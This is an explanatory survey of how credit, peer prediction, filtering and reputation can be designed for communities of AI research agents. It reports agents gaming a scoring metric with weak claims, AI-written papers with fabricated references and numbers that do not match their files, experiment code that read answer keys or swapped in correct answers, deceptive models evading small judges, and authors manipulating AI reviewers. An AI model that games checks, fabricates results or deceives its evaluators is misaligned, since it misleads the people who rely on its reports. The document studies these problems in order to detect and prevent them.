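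The alternative is to control identities. Burnat and Davidson cite John Douceur's 2002 argument that a distributed system can't prevent people from creating multiple identities unless it has a trusted authority or makes them spend a scarce resource. An authority could register each agent's owner and pay each owner only once for a finding. A fee for each identity would work if it exceeded the value of the extra credit. B's second identity gains it 0.17 and a third would gain it 0.08, so a fee of 0.1 would stop B at two identities. But the gains are ten times larger for a finding worth 10, so the fee would have to rise with the reward.

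Burnat and Davidson propose grouping similar contributions and dividing the credit among the groups. They tested this on data for training machine-learning models. Under ordinary Shapley payments, a contributor that submitted duplicates or near-duplicates under several names received 1.74 times what it would have received for honest submissions. Grouping reduced this to 0.96 times. Grouping by similarity cannot detect an owner who splits dissimilar data between accounts, so that case needs other evidence of ownership.

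Grouping contributors is especially hard when they are agents, because copies of one model that honestly reach the same finding may look like duplicates. Treating the copies as one contributor would underpay their owners, but paying for each copy in full would be too much, because the copies share mistakes and their agreement is therefore weaker evidence.

### Individual, team and Shapley rewards

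He and colleagues compared credit rules by using them to train agents. They planted 20 contradictions in each of several collections of software project documentation and asked groups of agents to find pairs of passages that contradicted each other. All the agents ran on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and each group's answer was the combined list of its members' claims.

An example from the study, with its scores converted to whole numbers, shows the difference between the rules. The group gains 4 points for a right finding and loses 1 for a wrong claim.

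| Agent | Claims | Own success | Team reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Findings P and Q, both right | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Second | Finding P, and one wrong claim | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Third | Three wrong claims | −3 | 4 | −3 |

The group has two distinct correct findings and four wrong claims, so it scores 4. A reward for individual success gives two agents full credit for finding P. A team reward gives the third agent as much as the others, although it made only mistakes. The Shapley value splits the credit for P between the agents that reported it and penalizes each agent for its own mistakes.

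For the main comparison, He and colleagues trained agents on F1, a score that combines precision (the share of claims that are right) with recall (the share of planted contradictions found). The table gives the results on new documents after 40 training steps.

| Reward | Recall, four agents | Precision, four agents | F1, four agents | F1, eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.2% | 33.3% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
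| Own success | 5.5% | 12.2% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| Team reward | 8.3% | 15.3% | 10.9% | 15.8% |
| Shapley credit | 9.2% | 58.4% | 15.9% | 20.1% |

An agent trained on its own success more than doubled its F1 when working alone, but groups of these agents scored lower than groups of untrained ones. This is partly because of how F1 is calculated. One more claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so an agent with an F1 of 10 per cent gains by making a claim that is only 6 per cent likely to be right. When several agents do this, their correct findings tend to overlap while their mistakes accumulate.

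A team reward avoids this conflict because every agent benefits when the group does better. But an agent that adds a good finding gets the same reward as one that adds three mistakes, so it is hard to tell during training which behaviour to encourage. If the reward is money, the sponsor also has to divide it, which weakens each agent's incentive to contribute. Suppose a check would raise the team's reward by 0.3 but carry a penalty of 0.1 for the agent that does it. The check is worthwhile for the agent if it receives the whole reward, as it can in training, but not if it receives a fifth of it.

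Shapley credit scored best on every measure, but its lead in F1 over untrained agents nearly disappeared in groups of eight. Even the trained groups of four found only about two of the 20 contradictions. A quarter of the reward was the team reward rather than the Shapley value, and agents passed half of each positive share to the agents whose messages they had cited. In a version of the task that split the documents among the agents, Shapley shares worked about as well without passing credit to cited agents.

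A good rule for sharing credit can't make up for a bad way of scoring the work. When He and colleagues scored agents only on recall, wrong claims carried no penalty. Agents rewarded for their own success went from making about one claim per run to making 36, and their precision fell from 34 to 5 per cent. With Shapley shares, precision fell much less, from 30 to 24 per cent. A heavy penalty for mistakes raised precision but also discouraged correct findings.

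He and colleagues argue that Shapley credit removes the incentive to copy, because agents that report the same finding have to split its value. In untrained groups of 16 that used a shared message board, agents converged on whatever one of them had published first, and reported fewer distinct pairs than agents that worked apart. However, the study reports no separate test of whether Shapley credit reduced copying. The rule also only weakens the incentive. If B copies A's finding, B gets half its value for almost no work and A loses half, because the Shapley value ignores who reported first. If B cites A, the citation payment returns half of B's share, but B still keeps a quarter of the value. The researchers also fixed the number of agents, so nobody could gain credit by adding copies of an agent.

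Better records might help. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a provenance graph, which records how results depend on earlier ones, so that software can pay every contributor a small royalty when a discovery earns money. But if agents write these records themselves, an agent that copies another's work has a reason to leave out its source. Burnat and Davidson make a similar point about a variant of the Shapley value that accounts for who came first. It relies on the order that contributors report and has no way to verify it.

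### Paying for reports that nobody can check

He and colleagues knew which contradictions they had planted, but there may be no known correct answer for judging an agent's opinion of a new idea. Peer prediction rewards the agent according to how well its reported opinion helps predict what other agents report.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this to language models. One agent's answer is the source and another's is the target. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after it sees the source's answer. The source then receives

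ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

Suppose two reviewers, a source and a target, judge whether arguments are sound. Each finds half of them sound, and honest reviewers agree 80 per cent of the time. When the source answers "sound", the expert raises its estimate of the probability that the target will agree from 0.5 to 0.8. The source gains ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, if the target agrees and loses 0.92 if it doesn't. An honest reviewer gains 0.19 on average. A reviewer that always answers "sound" without reading loses 0.22 on average, and one that always reports the opposite of its opinion loses 0.64.

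Simply rewarding agreement would be easier to exploit, because all the reviewers could earn the reward by always answering "sound". Under peer prediction, the expert would come to expect that answer with certainty, so giving it would earn ln(1/1), which is zero.

Qiu and colleagues draw on an earlier proof that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no agent gains by departing from it alone. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward. The proof assumes that all agents and experts share the same beliefs about how their answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and diverse enough pool comes close to this result even when beliefs differ.

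The theorem is about honesty, and an honest answer can still be wrong. An agent that shares a common misconception can receive a high reward for reporting it, because its answer helps predict the others' answers. Qiu and colleagues reply that a better-informed agent can often guess what mistakes others will make, so its answer may help the expert predict those mistakes. This works only if the expert can infer them from the agent's answer.

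Reviewers might also find something easier to agree on than the truth. If they judged arguments by length, they might agree every time. Once the expert had learned this, each report would earn ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, more than three times what an honest review earns. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes each agent has a single private answer, which the agent can only report or distort. Copies of one model could share such a shortcut without planning to.

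Qiu and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that malicious training had made less truthful, and retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on a judge model's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. In tests of whether a small model could tell honest answers from deceptive ones, judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

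These tests measured resistance to deception, not to shared error. Comparing the agents' answers can reveal a lie that only one of them tells, but not a misconception they all hold.

Peer prediction is also vulnerable to duplicate identities. Suppose the expert expects two reviewers to agree 80 per cent of the time. If one owner runs both and they always give the same answer, each earns 0.47 on every report instead of an average of 0.19. A designer can prevent this by scoring agents only against those with different owners, which, like Shapley credit, requires a reliable record of who owns each agent. Choosing agents that run on different models can also reduce shared bias.

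## How can scarce attention be directed to the ideas that deserve it?

Peer prediction can reward an honest review, but somebody must first decide which work to review. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 117 computer science papers for about $9 each, and checking a paper carefully can easily cost more. In some of He and colleagues' groups, a hub reads for everyone else, which saves the others' attention, but the hub still has to choose what to read.

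### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose agents produce 1,000 papers, of which 50 are good. A reviewer who passes 90 per cent of the good papers and 10 per cent of the bad ones will pass 45 good papers and 95 bad ones, because bad papers are so much more common. Having a second reviewer check these 140 papers can help a great deal, but it does not help if that reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first.

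| Reviews | Good papers passed | Bad papers passed | Share of passed papers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two, with independent errors | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Two, but the second passes half of the first's bad papers | 40.5 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Two, but the second repeats the first's errors | 45 | 95 | 32% |

Each passing review multiplies the odds that a paper is good by the reviewer's pass rate for good papers divided by its pass rate for bad ones. Here that factor is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds start at 1:19, rise to 9:19 after one passing review, and reach 81:19 after a second, independent one. If the second reviewer passes exactly the papers that the first one passed, its factor is 1 and the odds stay at 9:19.

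When papers become easier to write, a smaller share of them are good before review. If agents add 9,000 bad papers to the pile, the same reviewer passes 45 good papers and 995 bad ones, so 4 per cent of the papers that pass are good. Requiring papers to pass two independent reviews raises that share to 29 per cent.

Strict filtering also loses good work, and recovering it takes a lot of reading. In the original example, the first reviewer rejects 860 papers, of which five are good. Someone searching the rejected papers would have to read an average of 172 to find each good one.

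Real reviewers may be much less accurate than this imaginary one. Zhang and colleagues ran the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the manuscript, on 200 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The system gives no verdict, so they inferred one from each review. On this reading, it accepted 76 per cent of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52 per cent of those that ICLR had rejected.

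If the conference's decisions were right, passing the system's review multiplies the odds that a paper is good by only about 1.5. In the example, one such review would raise the share of good papers from 5 to 7 per cent. Raising it to 81 per cent would take twelve independent reviews, and only about two of the 50 good papers would pass them all. But conferences make mistakes, so the system may be better at recognising good papers than it appears from these figures.

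### Votes and popularity

Filtering papers by votes takes little extra effort because readers share judgments they have already made. But if readers choose what to read by votes, early votes can determine which papers get read at all.

In a simple model, two equally good papers start with one recommendation each. Each new agent picks one to read, with a probability equal to that paper's share of the recommendations so far, and then recommends it. After many agents, every possible split of the recommendations is equally likely, so half the time one paper ends up with more than three quarters of the attention by luck alone. Every agent judges what it reads correctly, unlike in an information cascade, where agents ignore their own evidence. The unlucky paper loses because few agents open it.

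Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this kind of feedback in the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors couldn't see other people's choices. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

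When people could see download counts, the gap between hits and failures widened, and different songs became hits in different worlds. One song ranked 26th among people who chose alone, first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered at the extremes, since the songs that did best among people choosing alone rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well.

Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, cite the Music Lab study and two others as evidence that seeing other people's judgments can change assessments, increase inequality or reduce diversity without improving accuracy. Scientific claims differ from the songs in the Music Lab study because an experiment can refute a popular claim, while a song has no correct rating. But testing a claim takes attention, and a claim that nobody reads will not be tested.

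Software can hide the votes on a paper until an agent has recorded its own judgment. This keeps the votes from influencing the judgment, but it does not help a paper that no agent reads. To give such papers a chance of being read, the software also has to choose some of each agent's reading without using the votes, for example at random.

### Tournaments of ideas

Instead of counting votes, a system can have a judge compare ideas two at a time and turn the results into Elo ratings, which chess players use. If ideas A and B have ratings Rᴬ and Rᴮ, the expected result for A is

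E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rᴮ − Rᴬ)/400)).

After the contest, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, E is A's predicted chance of winning, and K sets the size of the changes. An idea rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76 per cent of the time. With K = 32, the higher-rated idea gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it doesn't, so surprising results change the ratings more.

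*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini models that uses such a tournament. A scientist gives the system a research goal. One agent proposes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third ranks them by comparing pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate. An "evolution" agent then refines and combines the leading hypotheses, so most further work goes to ideas that have been winning. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the system spends most of its computation on verifying hypotheses, for example by checking them against the scientific literature.

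Across 203 research goals, hypotheses that Co-Scientist produced later had higher Elo ratings than earlier ones. But the system's own judge determines those ratings, and the 2025 version of *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* notes that they are not based on ground truth. More comparisons average out the judge's random mistakes but not a consistent bias. If the judge prefers confident writing, for example, the evolution agent may learn to produce it. Elo ratings are also relative, so even if every hypothesis in a tournament is false, one of them still ranks first.

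Gottweis and colleagues checked the judge in several ways. They compared Elo ratings with accuracy on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions with known answers, and report that the two agreed. They also found that staging a debate improved the ranking agent's rankings and made them depend less on the order in which it saw the ideas.

Human experts gave weaker support. On 11 research goals, they ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three other models, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist's average rank of 2.36 was the best of the four, but random ranking would average 2.5. The experts rated its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

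Laboratory tests provide evidence from outside the tournament. Several of the drugs and drug combinations that the system proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, worked against cancer cells in these tests. The results show that scientists and the system together found useful ideas, but because the scientists guided the system and chose which suggestions to test first, we can't tell how much the tournament contributed.

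### Can AI reviewers replace human ones?

Evidence on the quality of AI reviews has become much more favourable. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared 134 expert reviews of 124 papers with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Academics had submitted the papers to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts. The human reviews set a high standard, since 88 per cent of the 74 authors who answered a survey had rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

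OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the pairs of reviews, and three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs without knowing which review was the AI's. Times Higher Education reports that GPT-5.5 chose the AI review every time and the editors chose it 87 per cent of the time. If each editor judged all ten pairs, that is 26 of 30 judgments. The AI reviews cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

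An AI judge may favour text by another AI, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked reviewers' claims against the papers. They say the AI reviews won in every analysis. The editors' verdicts don't depend on an AI judge, but they cover only ten pairs. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI reviews.

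Two smaller comparisons of human and AI reviewers had conflicting results. In one, covering 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing the source of each review. They rated the reviews by three AI models higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

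The largest deployment of AI review so far was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in the full review phase received one AI review in addition to the human ones. The system produced these reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It examined each paper in five stages, ran code to check calculations, searched for earlier work, and then criticised and revised its own draft review.

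In a survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred the AI reviews to human reviews on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors. But respondents thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues, and the most common complaint in written comments was poor judgment of novelty and significance. The mix of respondents may also have affected the comparison. Authors supplied 65 per cent of the responses about human reviews but only 29 per cent of those about AI reviews, and they favoured the AI more strongly than committee members did.

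Biswas and colleagues then had a language model plant 783 errors in published papers, one at a time. The full system caught 64 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for a single prompt. It caught 76 per cent of correctness errors but only 45 per cent of errors about a paper's significance. The test did not count false alarms, which the filtering calculation also needs.

Neither of these studies tested AI reviewers as filters. RapidPeer told its reviewers to help authors revise and not to focus on whether a paper suited a journal, and the AAAI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Helpful reviews don't show that a reviewer can filter papers, because a reviewer can give an author excellent advice on a paper that nobody else should spend time on. Only 13.8 per cent of the committee members who answered the AAAI survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation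 of the paper.

Long reviews use up attention too. A team at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) asked expert scientists to judge each point in a review separately, then compared AI review systems on 78 papers. The team's own system made 4.7 points per paper with a precision of 95.5 per cent, while Stanford's made 11.1 with a precision of 59.8 per cent. Stanford's system therefore made more good points per paper (6.6 compared with 4.5), but it also made more bad ones (4.5 compared with about 0.2), which an author or editor would have to filter out. CMU designed both the winning system and the test, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

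### Misleading an AI reviewer

Authors have much to gain from misleading a filter, and AI reviewers seem easy to mislead. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that authors could strongly influence all the AI review systems it tested. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) proposes that an AI reviewer's scores should not systematically rise when an author changes only a paper's presentation and not its science. It finds that current AI reviewers fail this requirement. If such changes raise scores, authors will put effort into them that could have gone into research.

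*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes experiments in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. The Stanford AI review system's average scores for papers that ICLR accepted and rejected differed by 0.25 points, while human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52. The rewriting experiments used different reviewers from the Stanford comparison, and perhaps a different scale, but rewording may affect some AI reviewers' scores as much as a paper's quality does.

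AI reviews also resemble one another more than human reviews do. A second AI review may therefore repeat many of the first one's mistakes, which would put a pair of AI reviewers closer to the bottom of the filtering table than to the 81 per cent row. A human who makes more mistakes overall could still be a more useful second reviewer if those mistakes are different.

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026) adds that AI reviewers' apparent preference for AI-written papers comes largely from leniency towards low-quality work. Leniency is harmful when most papers are bad. If the reviewer in the example passed 20 per cent of bad papers instead of 10, the share of good papers among those it passed would fall from 32 to 19 per cent.

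Similar AI reviewers could also narrow the range of research. King and Worthington worry that AI reviews favour conventional ideas and may push papers towards the same arguments and conclusions. They still suggest that some journals could stop routinely using human reviewers. Authors would submit a paper with an AI review and their reply to it, and an editor would decide whether further AI or human reviews were needed. The editor could keep the prompts for any further AI review private, which would make it harder for authors to tailor their papers to the reviewer.

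### Looking at the code and logs

A reviewer who checks a paper against its code and results relies less on how well the paper reads. Zhang and colleagues tested what difference this makes, using 117 papers from three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. Each agent chose its own ideas in 13 areas of computer science, ran the experiments and wrote the papers.

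The Stanford system, which scored only the manuscripts, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 it would give an average human submission to ICLR. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with read-only access to the code and logs. Every agent's papers scored lower this time. Claude Code's average dropped by 0.85 points and Codex's by 0.42, so Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. The researchers inspected all 117 papers and their files themselves and concluded that none met the standard of a leading conference.

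| Agent | Manuscript-only score | Papers that did not match their files | Papers with fabricated references | Papers with too little experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Some of the mismatches were numbers that differed from the recorded results, and others were methods described in the paper but missing from the code. A reader could not have found either kind from the manuscript alone.

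The drop in scores is only a rough measure of the files' effect, because the two rounds of review also used different reviewers and instructions. Zhang and colleagues did not put human papers through the second round, and those might have lost points too. The mismatches are stronger evidence because the researchers verified them by hand.

Checking a paper against its files doesn't show whether it has enough evidence. Codex's papers nearly always matched their files, but two fifths of them had too little evidence, for example because they used one small dataset or ran an experiment with variable results only once. Running the code again would reproduce those results, along with most programming errors, without making the results more convincing. A reader still has to judge whether the experiment tests the claim, and the AAAI system was weakest at judging significance.

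It is therefore sensible to run the easy checks on everything first and save expert attention for what remains. Software can confirm that references exist and that reported numbers appear in the logs. This also makes better use of several reviewers, because a program that compares two numbers doesn't share a language model's bias toward well-written text.

### Reputation

The audit also suggests that knowing which agent wrote a paper can be useful. A reader who knew only that Codex wrote a paper could expect its results to match its files, but would usually be wrong to expect the same of a paper by Kimi Code.

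In the filtering example, suppose 30 per cent of one agent's papers are good instead of 5 per cent. Then 79 per cent of this agent's papers that pass the first reviewer will be good, almost the same share as after two independent reviews of papers by unknown agents. If only 1 per cent of an agent's papers are good, 8 per cent of those that pass the first reviewer will be good.

If readers ignore agents with poor reputations, those agents cannot show that they have improved. The scientists in Zollman's model made a similar mistake when they abandoned the better method after a few bad results and stopped collecting evidence about it. Readers may also ignore newcomers, who have had no bad results but have no reputation yet. Agents' reputations are also unstable because a developer can replace the model behind a name overnight, and an owner with a poor record can start again under a new name.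 Checking a random sample of every agent's work would keep the records up to date, and would take little effort where software can do the checking.

### Keeping a record of the evidence

These checks depend on the code, logs and sources being available. *Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) describes software that keeps a permanent record of what agents in a small research community publish, with entries that nobody can alter. An agent that finds a mistake publishes a correction that names the earlier entry and explains the change, so later readers can see what other work relied on the mistake.

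An agent that publishes an argument must state its claim, the claim's scope, its reasoning, its verdict and the purpose of the investigation. Pratt includes the purpose because evidence that justifies another cheap experiment may be much too weak for a medical recommendation. Agents must also declare which parts of an entry others may cite as evidence. A citation can point to a single cell in a table.

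The software checks that the required fields are filled in, but not whether their contents are true or sensible. Pratt hopes that having to fill in a field will make an agent consider it, but acknowledges that it may not. Pratt demonstrates a working version on an artificial example and does not claim that the science in it is accurate. No published test compares the quality of agents' work with and without the record.

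Symposium also leaves open what agents should read first. Pratt deliberately leaves reputation and trust scores to each community, and suggests that one agent could publish a regular "journal" of reviews that points out the best and worst work. The record would make checking less work for that agent, but it would still need to choose among hundreds of entries, and everyone could end up sharing its mistakes.

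Marchal and colleagues recommend broader principles for designers and governments. They want agents to demonstrate competence and make claims that others can test and refute, and they want technical systems to trace where information came from. They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience, because they fear that human review of agents' work could become obsolete. They support these principles with argument, not an experiment. Zhang and colleagues' audit gives some reason to value traceable evidence, but it does not test the whole framework.

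### Sending reviewers to neglected claims

Zong and Zhang propose a Community Verification Layer, a system for directing reviewers' attention. They note that researchers already check one another's work when they teach it, use its methods or build on its code, but usually don't share the results. The system would attach each check to a specific claim in a specific version of a paper.

The system would grade checks on a scale from 0 to 7. Noting that a paper is relevant to a topic is level 0, checking one step of a proof is level 2, running the supplied code is level 4, and repeating a study with new evidence is level 6. Many shallow endorsements could then no longer outweigh one thorough audit. Reviewers would record their own judgment before seeing anyone else's, which addresses both cascades and the feedback in the Music Lab experiment.

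To decide which check a reviewer should do next, Zong and Zhang suggest a priority score:

priority ∝ (fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain)/expected cost.

Fit is the reviewer's competence for the task. Value depends on the consequences if the claim is true or false. Independence is lower if the reviewer shares a laboratory, model or code with the authors. Marginal gain is how much this depth of checking would add to what people already know.

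Suppose two claims differ only in the factors below, on an invented scale:

| | Uncertainty | Value | Neglectedness | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous claim | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Obscure claim | 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

The obscure claim gets four times the priority of the famous one, although it is less valuable and takes more effort to check. A reviewer who ranked claims by popularity would check the famous one first.

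The formula may overcorrect for neglect because its factors overlap. People are usually more uncertain about a claim that nobody has checked, and the first check usually adds the most. A neglected claim can therefore score highly on uncertainty and marginal gain, and then again on neglectedness. The ranking in the table depends on how much weight neglect receives. Without the neglectedness column, the famous claim would rank first, with a score of 2.0 against 0.8 for the obscure one.

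A sponsor could avoid the overlap by multiplying the chance that a check would change the sponsor's plans by the amount that change would save, then subtracting the cost of the check. A claim's neglect would then matter only to the extent that it leaves the sponsor uncertain. Both methods require someone to estimate a claim's value, and authors who want attention have a reason to exaggerate it.

Zong and Zhang call their formula illustrative and propose pilot projects to estimate its terms and test whether high-priority checks are the useful ones. They report no results from such a pilot. Agents would make a first test fairly easy to run. Researchers could plant errors in a large collection of claims, as He and colleagues did with contradictions, and count how many the agents find with the same amount of checking when they choose claims by the formula, by popularity or at random.

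## What happened when AI agents were given their own research communities?

Zong and Zhang's scheme is still a proposal, but several groups have given agents a place to publish and let them organise much of the reading, reviewing and correcting themselves. In one of the largest experiments, 936 agents spent twelve weeks between August and November 2026 sharing a preprint server, a website for papers that no journal has reviewed. The organisers, led by researchers at the paper-discussion platform alphaXiv, published their report, *A Society of AI Scientists*, on 19 November. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

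### What people decided and what agents did

The experiment began with one laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35. The people who ran each laboratory chose the AI models, research topics and budgets and set up the hardware, but they were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers.

The agents wrote 936 studies with code and data, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Most of the experiments trained or examined open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running code. About two thirds of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, so the community was less diverse than one would expect from the number of laboratories.

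The report has not been through peer review. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* adds that the laboratories themselves reported how much their people had intervened, and that nobody fully verified these accounts. If some people fixed bugs or steered agents away from weak ideas without saying so, the results would overstate what agents can do alone.

### Corrections and negative results

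In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections in all, often within hours of announcing a result. Correcting mistakes quickly is part of good research, but this count leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, and agents might have needed fewer corrections if they had waited longer to announce results.

The agents also published many failures. Only 22.6 per cent of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Maier reports that once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. A public record of failures can help other agents avoid repeating them, if it describes them accurately.

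Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68 per cent treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. Suppose a new method raises an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, and a study tests the old and new methods on 50 tasks each. The study will fail to find a significant difference more than 80 per cent of the time. If its author concludes that the new method does nothing, other agents may abandon it, as the scientists in Zollman's model sometimes abandon the better method.

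Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, a service that was receiving too many requests returned thousands of errors, and the agents plotted these as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

Some agents audited studies by recalculating the main findings from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. So these studies reported their outputs accurately, unlike many of the papers in Zhang and colleagues' audit. But the outputs could still be wrong if the programs that produced them had errors.

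### The agents' journal

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with an agent as its editor. The journal's 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, less than four cents each.

When a credit outage stopped the referees, the editor instead read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes. One program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key. Another study's prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. An audit that only recalculated results from saved files could easily have missed the replaced answers, because the files would already contain them.

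A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that test answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Referees who read only the text were much less useful. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because their authors had disclosed the limitation. An objection was only 1.1 times as likely for a broken draft as for a corrected one, so it barely helped the editor tell the two apart. Such referees could also discourage honesty, since an author who hid the weakness might escape the objection.

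Referees' criticisms became more informative when a guest editor turned them into experiments. The editor wrote 276 of them as scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had classed as major, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

Soha reports that running the code reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. According to Maier, these cases are individual criticisms, not studies. Several criticisms may have concerned the same paper, and referees presumably focused on claims that looked doubtful, so the figure does not give the share of studies with false conclusions. It is better evidence about the referees' judgment. Half of the criticisms they considered major did not change the conclusion when tested, while a fifth of those they considered minor reversed it.

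### Careful work with few new ideas

The organisers compared 202 of the agents' studies with matched human preprints from the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models rated the full texts on a ten-point scale, without seeing who wrote them.

| Quality | Agents' average score minus people's |
|---|---|
| Fit between claims and evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
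| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' large lead for keeping claims in line with evidence is surprising, because their own journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. Perhaps human preprints overclaim even more, or perhaps the Gemini judges took cautious wording as a sign of cautious reasoning. Maier reports that all 21 set-ups for judging papers from their text alone failed a basic check involving text with its words scrambled, which is a reason to doubt judges of this kind.

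The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The ratings are therefore stronger evidence for the first laboratory's procedure than for the wider community, which had access to the same server and chat rooms.

The organisers also compared agent and human research on continual learning, the problem of training a model on new material without it forgetting what it already knows. This was the agents' largest line of research. The comparison covered 125 of the agents' studies and 166 human papers that leading conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026.

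| | Human papers | Agents' studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 76% | 11% |

Conference reviewers had selected the human papers partly for their novelty, while the agents' studies had gone through no comparable selection, which must account for some of the gap. But the agents also attempted different work. Most of their studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built themselves, without proposing a solution. Even when people and agents asked the same question, only people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that the rest of the field could use. The agents in Station also tended to choose questions that were easy to investigate.

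### Did agents build on one another's work?

Studies that each build on the last form a chain of citations. In the alphaXiv community, these chains were no longer than random citation would produce. Soha also reports that agents preferred to cite work from their own group. This evidence suggests that the community worked more like many separate groups in parallel than like Polanyi's helpers, who each add to a single puzzle.

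In controlled trials, agents that saw one another's scores crowded around an early leader and explored less. The University of Chicago's *What If AI Scientists Could Talk to Each Other* describes Agent4Science, a new platform where agents communicate, criticise and extend one another's work while people configure and direct them. The platform may face the same problem if it displays scores or votes. Its developers expect agents to learn rapidly from each other, but the alphaXiv results suggest that access to each other's work does not guarantee this.

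*AgentRxiv* reports a more encouraging result on a much narrower task. Its agents looked for better ways to prompt OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to solve MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. One laboratory of agents wrote 40 papers, reading five of its own earlier papers and five from a public archive before each one. GPT-4o mini solved 70.2 per cent of the problems without help and 78.2 per cent with the best method the laboratory found. When several laboratories shared their papers, the best score was about 79.8 per cent, a relative gain of 13.7 per cent over the starting score.

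The difference between one laboratory and several was about eight problems out of 500, which could easily be due to chance. Both results are also inflated, because the agents tried many methods on the same 500 problems and reported the most successful. On tests in other subjects, the best method improved scores by only 3.3 per cent on average. Running laboratories in parallel produced discoveries sooner but used computation less efficiently, so the experiment does not show that sharing beats working apart when both use the same amount of computation.

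### Station and central direction

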